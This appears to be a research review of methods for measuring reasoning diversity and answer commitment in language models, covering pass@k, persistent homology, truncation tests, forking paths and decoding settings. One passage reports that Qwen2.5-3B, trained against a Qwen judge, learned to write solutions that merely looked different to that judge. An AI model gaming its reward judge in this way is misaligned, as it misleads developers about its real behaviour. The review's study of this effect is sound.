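The scores detect complete collapse better than partial narrowing. Lee and colleagues tested the scores on pairs of equally large sets of solutions, in which one set covered one more approach than the other. The scores usually ranked the sets correctly when one set had one approach and the other had two, but they were much less reliable for two versus three or three versus four. A steady score therefore does not rule out the loss of some approaches.

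An AI judge that reads the solutions can ignore some of these surface differences. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, but it was reliable only on clear cases. It disagreed with 2 of the 64 labels on which both annotators had agreed, and with 10 of the 16 that the researchers had to settle themselves.

The judge's instructions also affect the count. In early trials, the judge often counted two solutions as different because they used different notation or one had an extra checking step. Lee and colleagues then instructed it to merge solutions whenever the difference was doubtful, which reduces false splits but may also hide real differences.

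A judge becomes much less trustworthy if a model has trained against it. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for correct solutions that a Qwen judge classed as unusual. By that judge's count, the average number of approaches in a set of 16 correct solutions fell by 18% during training, from 2.03 to 1.66. GPT-5.2, which was not used in the training, counted a fall of 38%, from 2.30 to 1.43. The model had learned to write solutions that looked different to the Qwen judge. An evaluation should therefore use a judge that was not used in training.

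### Persistent homology

Persistent homology is a mathematical technique for describing the shape of a set of points. To apply it to text, researchers represent each text as a point using its embedding, then connect all points closer together than some threshold. As the threshold rises from zero, separate points merge into groups, and connected points can form loops that later fill in. The lifetime of a group or loop is d − b, where b is the threshold at which it appears and d is the threshold at which it disappears.

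Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, combine these lifetimes into a single diversity score:

$$\text{PLDiv} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_i (d_i - b_i)^2$$

Each term is the squared lifetime divided by 4, which is the area of a triangle with the lifetime as its base and half the lifetime as its height. Groups and loops have separate scores. For three points at positions 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the first two merge at a threshold of 1 and the third joins them at 4, so the group score is (1² + 4²)/4 = 4.25. Because the lifetimes are squared, points far from the rest contribute most of the score.

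To test whether the score detects collapse, Ba and colleagues took 90 pairs of traces, where both traces in a pair reached the same correct answer to the same problem. They replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the steps in one trace with paraphrases of the matching steps in the other. They represented each step as a point and linked the points in order. Both traces start at the same question and end at the same answer, so they form a loop when the steps in between differ. The loop narrows as those steps become more alike.

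When all the steps were replaced, the loop score fell by 59.5% and the group score by 9.0%. The Vendi score, an effective number of texts calculated from the similarities between their embeddings, fell by only 4.2%. A word-overlap score based on Self-BLEU fell by 17.9% overall, but it fell for only 66 of the 90 pairs, compared with 86 for the loop score.

The loop score was therefore the more sensitive measure of collapse that the researchers had created by paraphrasing. The experiment did not test whether the score detects a model's own loss of strategies, or how well it works on large sets of samples.

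Exact copies also add nothing to PLDiv, because identical points merge at a threshold of zero. In the earlier example, if the 28 traces with the most common strategy were identical, and the three with the next most common strategy were also identical, the group score would be the same as for one trace of each strategy. If the 28 differed only in wording, each would add to the score. Doubling all the distances between points quadruples the score, so results from different embedding models are not comparable.

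### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If n samples for a problem include c correct ones, the standard estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@k is one minus the probability that k answers drawn from a problem's n samples are all wrong. If 8 of 32 samples are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 10,626/35,960, or 0.70. Researchers then average the result over all problems.

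*LUMOS* (2026) points out that the pass@k formula ignores how correct solutions differ, so a high score does not by itself show varied reasoning, though it is sometimes read that way. A model that uses a single method and often makes arithmetic slips can still come close to 100%, while a model that divides its attempts evenly among three methods but succeeds only 2% of the time has a pass@32 of 48%.

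Variety among solutions raises pass@k when accuracy stays the same. Lee and colleagues had models solve problems by following different plans, then built solution sets of equal size that covered more or fewer approaches. The expected accuracy of a single solution was the same in every set, but pass@k was higher in the sets with more approaches. When two models differ in accuracy, however, a gap in pass@k could come from either accuracy or variety.

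A further problem is that pass@k gives more credit for rarely solved problems as k grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ. Larger values of k shift the weight towards low values of τ, and at k = 32 the weighted average of τ is about 3%. As k approaches infinity, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving.

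At that point, a lucky guess counts as much as sound reasoning. Eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 90% of the time, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32.

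## Finding when a single trace settles on its answer

Repeated samples show how much a model's solutions differ, but not when each trace settles on an answer. To find that point, researchers interrupt a trace partway through and either force the model to answer immediately or have it continue from the same text many times and record its final answers.

Forcing an early answer and sampling repeated continuations can give different results. Suppose a model always multiplies 37 by 48 correctly when it writes out the steps. If researchers force an answer after the first sentence, the model may guess wrong, and it becomes confident only once it has finished the calculation. Yet every continuation from the start ends at 1,776. Forced answers show when the model can state its answer, but only repeated continuations directly measure the loss of alternatives, because they show whether the trace could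 still end differently.

### The truncation test

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) developed a test based on forced answers. They let a model write a complete trace, split it into sentences, and made shortened versions containing no sentences, the first sentence, the first two, and so on. They ended each version with the marker that closes the model's reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and the model completed the answer by greedy decoding.

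The confidence after sentence i is the probability of the most likely first token of the forced answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence the most:

$$p_i = \max_x P(x \mid \text{first } i \text{ sentences}), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.10 with no reasoning, and 0.12, 0.20, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.90 after the first through fifth sentences. The changes are +0.02, +0.08, +0.65, −0.02 and +0.07, so the boundary is the third sentence.

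This formula measures confidence in any answer, so the largest jump could mark a wrong guess that the model later drops. Scalena and colleagues found that this rarely happens. Confidence after the boundary stayed above the halfway point between its starting and final values in every trace, and the forced answers almost always matched the final one.

Other papers define commitment differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the earliest point at which the forced answer is correct. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes that point from the point of stability, from which the forced answer stays correct. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the forced answers after each of five sentences are 8, 12, 9, 12 and 12. The forced answer is first correct after the second sentence but is stable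 only from the fourth.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applies a stability rule to wrong answers. In 33.8% of the errors that a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model made on multiple-choice questions, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the trace and stayed ahead.

### Where the boundary falls

Scalena and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They used two sets of competition math problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), a set of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). Gemma reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens on average, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

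The change was usually abrupt. In 3,119 MATH-500 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

Scalena and colleagues' choice of traces favours sharp jumps in confidence. They excluded a trace if the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or if its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 overall. Confidence also can't exceed 1, so after a jump from 0.20 to 0.85 it can rise by at most another 0.15 unless it falls first.

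However, the filter could have let through a gradual rise. A trace that climbed from 0.1 to 0.9 in eight equal steps would have stayed in the sample with a ratio of 1. The result is therefore good evidence that answers often appear suddenly when reasoning helps, but it does not describe all traces. A sudden rise may also mean only that the model finished a calculation, as in the multiplication example, rather than that it dropped a rival answer.

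The test uses only the first token of an answer, so it cannot distinguish 49 from 420 if both begin with the token "4". Scalena and colleagues also excluded traces with such collisions, which made up about 9% of the total but 57% of Gemma's 90 traces on AIME 2025.

They concluded that the boundary's position depends more on the model family than on task difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that difficulty had a large effect. They forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, both methods could often predict the final answer from the beginning of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually.

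The gradual rise is an average over many questions, so individual traces could still jump sharply. If every trace jumps once, but each at a different point, the average rises smoothly.

The filter may also explain part of the disagreement about difficulty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 0.9 throughout. Scalena and colleagues would have excluded such a trace whenever the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so we can learn little about easy questions from their boundary positions. All three of their models were also post-trained, so we can't tell from the experiment whether post-training moves the boundary.

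### Whether the text after the boundary matters

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by adding or subtracting between 1 and 5, then forced the model to answer again.

| Share of numbers altered | Original answer kept, numbers before the boundary altered | Original answer kept, numbers after the boundary altered |
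|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the later numbers, the model could still read the original text up to the boundary, but when they altered the earlier numbers, they also removed the rest of the trace, so the model had no correct later text to use. A fairer test would alter the early numbers and keep the rest of the trace.

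Altering half of the numbers in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so that text still had some effect, even though the model rarely needs it to reach its answer.

Early stopping is a more practical check. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when gpt-oss-20b had reached its final answer on MATH-500, then cut the trace at that point. Stopping at the first detection saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Some of the lost accuracy came from stopping before the model had reached its final answer, so the text after that point contributes less than these figures suggest.

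Words such as "wait" and "but" are not reliable signs that an answer is still open. In all three models, sentences opened with such words about as often after the boundary as before it. These words are more informative about a trace as a whole. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, Boppana and colleagues found about half as many reconsiderations, realizations and reversals per step when the probe was confident throughout as in the other traces. They found no consistent link between the timing of these passages and shifts in the probe's prediction.

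### Guesses that the model later drops

The truncation test also shows whether a trace reaches other answers before its final one. Scalena and colleagues count an intermediate guess when the forced answer differs from the final one and confidence is more than halfway from its starting value to its final value. In the example where confidence goes from 0.10 to 0.90, it must be above 0.50. By this measure, 41% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500 and 65% on GPQA-Diamond contained at least one intermediate guess.

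On mathematics problems, some of these guesses may be partial results. One of Gemma's intermediate guesses was 21 on a problem whose final answer was 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, so 21 was probably a step in the calculation rather than a candidate answer.

GPQA-Diamond answers are option letters, so a guess there cannot be a subtotal. This makes the 65% figure better evidence that a trace can favour one answer and then move to another, although the model might not have stated the earlier answer unless forced. Longer traces also tended to contain more guesses on every benchmark except AIME 2025, which fits a model that considers alternatives one after another.

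Different traces for the same problem tend to contain the same guesses. Scalena and colleagues measured the overlap between two traces as the number of guesses they share divided by the number of distinct guesses in both. If one trace contains the guesses 12, 15 and 20 and another contains 12, 15 and 18, they share two of four distinct guesses, so the overlap is 0.5. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the median overlap was 0.71.

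This overlap suggests that new samples often revisit the same wrong answers, even though each trace changes its answer along the way. But shared subtotals would also raise the overlap, and two traces can reach the same guess by different strategies, so it is only indirect evidence of collapse across samples.

### Resampling from every token

To find where a trace could still have ended differently, researchers have to sample new continuations from points along it. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this at every token of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They first generated one answer with greedy decoding. At each position in it, they took up to ten possible next tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each.

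They then combined the results into a distribution over final answers:

$$o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

Here P(w | x₍<t₎) is the probability of token w given the text before position t, and o₍t,w₎ is the distribution of final answers among the continuations that start with w. Suppose "Factor" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to the correct answer 90% of the time, while "Using" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to it 40% of the time. Before the model picks a token, the chance of a correct answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%, and picking "Using" lowers it to 40%.

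Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to find sudden changes in this distribution. They found at least one in 63% of questions that required joining the last letters of several names, 43% of MMLU questions and 27% of GSM8K questions, but in none of the coin-flip puzzles. They analysed only about 30 questions per task, because analysing each trace required generating about a million tokens.

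In one example, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth and a film role. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote the name "Mia" in its first reasoning step. From then on, the continuations converged on Mia Sara, who has the same birthday but was born in a different year.

Thirty samples give a noisy estimate. If half of all continuations end in a given answer, the estimated share has a standard error of 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 samples. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the analysis with 200 samples for 100 MMLU questions and 1,000 samples for two of them. They used an ordinary post-trained Llama model and a reasoning model, each with 8 billion parameters.

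With more samples, the distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at only a few points. Differences between repeated estimates shrank with the inverse square root of the number of samples, as expected from sampling noise. Much of the volatility in studies with fewer samples is therefore noise, but some of the sharp changes are real.

These forks show one way a trace loses alternatives. Several answers are possible until the decoding rule picks a token, and later text builds on that token. The 2026 results cover only multiple-choice questions and short continuations, of at most 400 tokens for the ordinary model and 1,536 for the reasoning model. Longer traces would give the model more room to recover.

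### Starting from a flawed beginning

In *ParaThinker* (2025), Wen, Su and colleagues proposed that a model's first few tokens can lock it into a poor line of reasoning, which they called "tunnel vision". To test this, they collected wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, kept the first 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens of each, and had the same model continue from each beginning 16 times. Accuracy fell as the flawed beginning got longer.

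This design will show a drop in accuracy whenever a trace's beginning affects its chance of success. A model's usual accuracy on a problem is an average over all the beginnings it might write, and failed traces have more of the weaker ones. Suppose half of a model's beginnings lead to success 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Three quarters of failed traces then have the weaker kind of beginning, so new continuations from the beginnings of failed traces succeed 50% of the time. This is a drop of 10 points, even though no beginning rules out success.

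The size of the drop is therefore more informative than its existence. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a drop of nearly 20 percentage points when models with up to 32 billion parameters continued from the first 15% of a failed trace. This is a large effect for such a short beginning, but it is based on only ten traces per model. Neither experiment supports Wen and colleagues' claim that a model "cannot recover" from a flawed start.

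Another approach is to insert faulty text from another source into a model's reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 distilled models of 7 to 70 billion parameters either a smaller model's wrong solutions or reasoning about a different question. Most models could identify the unrelated reasoning as irrelevant when asked directly, but they often continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning, and accuracy fell sharply. The larger models recovered less well than the smaller ones from short irrelevant insertions.

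Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution raised accuracy substantially, though not to the level the models reached when they started from scratch. In many cases, then, the models could still reach the correct answer but did not do so without the added prompt.

Lock-in is common, but reasoning models sometimes recover unaided, and how often they do varies with the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often traces with a detected failure still ended in the correct answer. On tasks that benefit from step-by-step work, models trained for long reasoning recovered two to three times as often as ordinary post-trained models. The long-reasoning models still recovered only 23% of the time on one set of visual puzzles, and the ordinary models recovered more often on a logic test that depends more on recognising patterns.

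### Thinking traps and restarts

Chen, Yu and colleagues looked for lock-in among reasoning models' failures in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026). They define a thinking trap as the earliest wrong assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that severely restricts the reasoning after it. An AI judge, GLM-4.7, read 484 failed traces from four models on a selected set of hard mathematics problems and found a trap in 89% of the traces.

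Most wrong solutions contain a first serious mistake, and the judge was given the correct answers and told to identify exactly one trap, although it could report none. This figure therefore does not show that 89% of failures were beyond recovery. Two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions and reached 93% agreement.

The labels are also an imperfect guide to whether a trace recovered. While preparing training data, Chen and colleagues discarded 406 of 4,680 traces because the judge had decided that they never escaped their traps even though their final answers were correct.

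Resampling gives more direct evidence. The researchers cut failed traces either at the trap, removing the mistake, or at a later passage where the model had questioned its reasoning or tried another approach. They then let the model continue. For gpt-oss-20b, 17.5% of continuations were correct after a cut at the trap and 6.7% after a later cut. The figures were 16.5% and 10.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 13.9% and 9.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model.

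Leaving the mistake in the text therefore made success less likely, even when the model was already checking its work. But more than 80% of continuations failed without the mistake, so it was not the only cause of failure.

Chen and colleagues then trained a small model to predict where a trace had gone wrong and how likely it was to recover. When recovery looked unlikely, their system cut the trace before the predicted trap and restarted from there, sometimes at a higher temperature or with an instruction to rethink the problem. On five benchmarks, they compared its accuracy with the average accuracy of four ordinary traces per problem.

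| Model | Failures with a trap | Accuracy without restarts | Accuracy with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92.9% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 91.7% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Restarts helped the three smaller models but not the largest. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model's traces are often nearly correct, so cutting them can discard useful work. The restarts used 31% more tokens than the ordinary traces, which may explain some of the gains.

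Cutting every trace at a fixed point and restarting from there gave gpt-oss-20b much of the gain it got from cutting at predicted traps. On four of the benchmarks, it averaged 71.5% without restarts, between 72.6% and 73.1% with fixed cuts, and 73.9% with predicted cuts. The 4-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from fixed cuts, but predicted cuts raised its average from 54.0% to 56.4%.

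### The topology of one trace

Persistent homology can also describe how ideas connect within a single trace. In *Reasoning is topologically simple*, Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026) treat each word as a point and connect all the words in each sentence. If one sentence contains "factor" and "root", another "root" and "graph", and a third "factor" and "graph", the three words form a loop with a hole. A later sentence that contains all three words fills the hole.

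Kapulkin and Kershaw add up the lifetimes of the holes, measured in sentences, and divide the sum by the average total for randomly shuffled versions of the same text. A score below 1 means the trace has fewer or shorter-lived holes than shuffled text does.

They scored the first 100 sentences of traces from 48 open-weight models on 30 problems from AIME 2026. More capable models tended to have lower scores, which had a rank correlation of −0.444 with a general capability index. Differences in writing style could explain part of this, because the method treats synonyms and different forms of a word as separate points.

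The score measures how a trace combines ideas, not how many solutions it considers. A trace that tries three methods and relates them to each other can score lower than one that follows a single method in scattered vocabulary. The score also misses any change of approach after the first 100 sentences. For both reasons, a low score is not evidence of collapse.

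## Checking whether the decoding rule causes the narrowing

A model's traces can look alike because the model gives other strategies little probability, or because the decoding rule never picks them. To tell which, researchers can vary the decoding rule while keeping the weights and prompt fixed, and count the valid strategies under each setting. The baseline is a temperature of 1 with no truncation, because sampling then follows the model's probabilities. If a strategy appears at baseline but never under the usual settings, the decoding rule was suppressing it.

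### What a common setting removes

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly because lower temperatures make loops more likely. Many researchers use a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9 or 0.95.

Suppose a model starts with "Factor" with probability 0.90 and with "Using", for the quadratic formula, with probability 0.10. A temperature of 0.6 raises both probabilities to the power 1/0.6 and rescales them, so the probability of "Using" becomes:

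$$\frac{0.10^{1/0.6}}{0.10^{1/0.6}+0.90^{1/0.6}}=\frac{0.0215}{0.0215+0.8390}=0.025$$

"Factor" now has a probability of 0.975. That exceeds 0.95 on its own, so a top-p of 0.95 discards "Using".

| Setting | Probability of "Using" | Chance of seeing it in 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.10 | 97% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.10 | 97% |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 0.025 | 56% |
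| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0% |

Neither setting alone removes the option, but together they remove the less likely of two options whenever its original probability is below about 0.146. Taking more samples does not bring it back.

A low temperature reduces a strategy's probability even more when the strategy can begin in several ways. If five different words could introduce the formula, each with probability 0.02, a temperature of 0.6 cuts their combined probability from 0.10 to 0.009.

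Removing one opening does not always remove the method, since a trace may start by factoring and switch to the formula later. The calculation therefore shows how a decoding rule could hide a strategy, but we need to sample traces to find out whether it does.

### Correct answers that greedy decoding misses

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that greedy decoding collapses a model's many reasoning paths into one. For each problem, they compared one greedy trace with 8 to 32 traces sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. The problems came from GSM8K and SVAMP, which contain arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA, which contains yes/no questions that require several facts.

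They combined the sampled traces into a graph. They split each trace into steps, embedded each step, and averaged the embeddings from the start of the trace up to each step. They merged two partial traces into one node when their averages were similar enough, so traces that begin alike share nodes until they diverge. With 16 samples, a typical arithmetic problem had about four to six distinct paths.

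Joshi and colleagues call a problem a "collapsed failure" if the greedy trace is wrong but at least one sampled trace is correct. They report the following averages over the three datasets:

| Model | Greedy accuracy | At least one of 16 samples correct | Greedy failures that were collapsed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 67% | 82% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62% | 73% | 26% |
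| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 64% | 72% | 21% |

These figures are weak evidence. The caption of the original table describes the values as "simulated", so they may not be measurements. They are also hard to reconcile. If accuracy rises from 67% to 82%, sampling must have corrected at least 15 of every 33 greedy failures, or 45%, rather than 31%. Averaging over three datasets could explain some of the difference.

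The design also favours sampling, which gets 16 attempts while greedy decoding gets one. On a yes/no question, 16 random guesses include the right answer more than 99.99% of the time. A correct sample may also use the same method as the greedy trace but avoid its arithmetic error. The graph can't rule this out, because it can put traces on different branches when they differ only in the order of calculation. In the paper's illustration, adding Monday's ticket sales before Tuesday's is a different branch from adding them in the reverse order.

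Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) provide better evidence that greedy decoding misses correct answers in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They tested four models on programming, on mathematics, and on multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. They tried at least 16 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2, and usually sampled 1,500 answers per question at each.

Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. In one, greedy decoding solved the question and success declined as the temperature rose. In the other, greedy decoding failed, and success rose to a single peak at a positive temperature and then declined. Some of these peaks occurred at temperatures very close to zero, so a little randomness was enough to avoid the wrong greedy answer. Luck cannot easily explain the programming results, because unit tests checked each solution.

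Models do best on different questions at different temperatures, which suggests mixing temperatures across samples. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that mixing gained 7.3 percentage points over a single temperature, averaged over four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mix and found that it beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples. Most of that advantage disappeared when they tuned a single temperature to the number of samples. Both papers measured whether models solved problems, so neither shows how many strategies the models used.

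Greedy decoding can also produce different traces when the same prompt is run again. Joshi and colleagues explain that small rounding differences, which can depend on what else a server is processing, may swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. The rest of the trace can then diverge, so a fixed-weights test should repeat the greedy condition too.

### Drawing better answers from a base model

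A different decoding rule can make a base model much more accurate without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think*, Karan and Du (2025) sample from a "power distribution". To form this distribution, they raise the probability p of each complete trace to a power α and rescale the results, so likely traces become even more likely.

Lowering the temperature is not equivalent, because it sharpens one token at a time without considering what comes later. Suppose "Factor" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six equally likely traces, each with an overall probability of 0.1, while "Using" leads to one trace with a probability of 0.4. With α = 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, the weights for the first token are:

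| Rule | Weight of "Factor" | Weight of "Using" | Chance of "Using" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 31% |
| Power distribution | 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 73% |

Computing the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible trace, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. The algorithm replaces the current version x with the new version x′ with probability:

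$$A=\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ as a rewrite of x. Including it corrects for the model proposing some versions more often than others. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds the next block. The process uses α = 4 and generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the single-attempt accuracies on mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) were:

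| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The base model could therefore already write many correct solutions that ordinary sampling rarely produced. But lowering the temperature alone gave 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH-500. Both methods improved accuracy by concentrating probability on likely traces, so these results help explain why developers choose settings that narrow the output. They don't show that the usual settings prevent the model from using useful strategies.

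Karan and Du say that power sampling avoids a loss of diversity, based on the spread of trace likelihoods and on pass@k, but they did not count strategies. On MATH-500, power sampling beat the base model's pass@k when k was small and matched it when k was large. It found correct answers in fewer attempts, but these results don't show that it solved problems the base model could not.

Several later methods build on the same idea. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses entropy to guide power sampling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) also favours traces for which the network's predictions stay uncertain until its later layers. This method beat power sampling in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of about 4 points. The paper uses "entropy collapse" to mean the fall in uncertainty from layer to layer, not the loss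 of alternative strategies.

### Branching at chosen tokens

Other decoding rules try to add variety only where it matters. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) first generates up to 2,048 tokens with greedy decoding. It then chooses the position where the model appears least confident, samples 32 continuations from there, and takes a majority vote. EAGER, a related method the paper describes, instead branches while the model is writing, using a threshold tuned in advance.

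Fork-Think used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than sampling 32 traces from the beginning. Accuracy was usually similar. Qwen3-8B scored 81.8% on AIME 2024 with Fork-Think and 80.1% with ordinary parallel traces, but an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 66.9% to 62.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

It is doubtful that these results come from branching at uncertain tokens. The method scores each position by the average log-probability of the ten most likely tokens, then picks the position with the lowest score. Ten tokens at 0.1 each have an average of −2.3, but one token at 0.991 and nine at 0.001 have an average of −6.2. The published formula therefore selects the positions where the model is most certain. This may be a sign error in the paper rather than in the code.

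The choice of where to fork also made little difference in a test with the DeepSeek model on AIME 2024. Forking at the position with the lowest score, the highest score or the highest entropy gave 86.0% accuracy, the same as ordinary parallel traces. The most common forking tokens were symbols such as "=", "+" and digits, which are more likely to change a calculation than to introduce a new strategy.

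Al-Khalili and colleagues also found that some later forks gave higher accuracy than sampling from the start, whereas Yang's dissertation found that late branching made majority votes less accurate. The Fork-Think comparison groups different problems by where their forks occurred, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the problems with later forks may have been easier.

### Why post-trained models respond less

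If a model has already put nearly all its probability on one token, the decoding rule can remove little. For example, a temperature of 0.6 raises a top-token probability of 0.998 only to 0.99997. In their work on the branching factor, Yang and colleagues tested whether such concentration makes post-trained models less sensitive to decoding settings. They compared accuracy on science and mathematics questions from MMLU under a common decoding setting and under sampling from the full distribution.

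| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, no truncation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

The post-trained models lost less accuracy than the base models of the same size, which fits the explanation that they have fewer branches open. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost a fifth of its accuracy, so decoding settings still matter after post-training.

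Accuracy is also an indirect test of variety. If a new decoding setting moved half of a model's traces from factoring to the quadratic formula, and both methods worked equally well, accuracy would stay the same even though the mix of strategies had changed.

### What a higher temperature costs

All five models in Yang and colleagues' comparison became less accurate as the decoding settings became less restrictive. Temperatures above 1 are even riskier, because they make the model more likely to pick one of the many tokens that make no sense in context.

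Suppose 10,000 unsuitable tokens equally share a total probability of 0.0001 at each step, and one suitable token has the rest. At a temperature of 1, the chance of picking at least one unsuitable token in 100 steps is 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, their combined probability rises to 0.044 per step, and the chance of picking at least one in 100 steps rises to 99%.

Incoherent traces differ from each other in many ways, so a diversity score that includes them can rise while the number of useful strategies falls. Researchers should therefore count strategies only among correct traces and use rarefaction when one setting yields more correct traces than another.

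They should report accuracy alongside the count. A higher temperature may cause more errors in a long method than in a short one, so the long method can disappear from the correct traces even if the model attempts it more often.

### Sampling without truncation on puzzles with known answers

In the closest experiment to a direct test, Hou and Tang (2026, *Many Solutions, One Answer*) gave six open-weight models puzzles whose valid answers were all known, such as assigning five items to five values under a list of restrictions. Each puzzle had two, four or six valid answers, and the prompt said that any of them was acceptable. They sampled 32 responses per puzzle and measured variety only among the valid ones.

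OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct ran at a temperature of 1 with no top-p truncation. Like the other five models, it still gave one solution far more often than even sampling would predict, so truncation and a low temperature cannot be the cause for OLMo. On problems with six solutions, the most common one made up roughly 54% to 73% of valid answers across the models, compared with about 26% expected from even sampling.

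The models could reach the other solutions. On the six-solution problems, the three models that Hou and Tang studied most closely gave the rarest solution in only 4% to 10% of responses. When extra facts ruled out every other solution, the models found the remaining one at least 95% of the time. The extra facts also made the problems easier, so this result shows that a model can produce a solution, but not that it considered that solution when answering without those facts.

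Randomising the order in which the prompt presented the puzzle, or the search order it specified, increased the variety of valid answers by 11 to 49 percentage points. In 21 of 22 comparisons, the loss of validity stayed within limits set in advance. Changing the temperature and asking the model to pick a solution at random were both less effective.

These results concern different final answers, not different strategies for reaching the same answer. Running the same test on strategies would require many independent traces per problem under each decoding rule.

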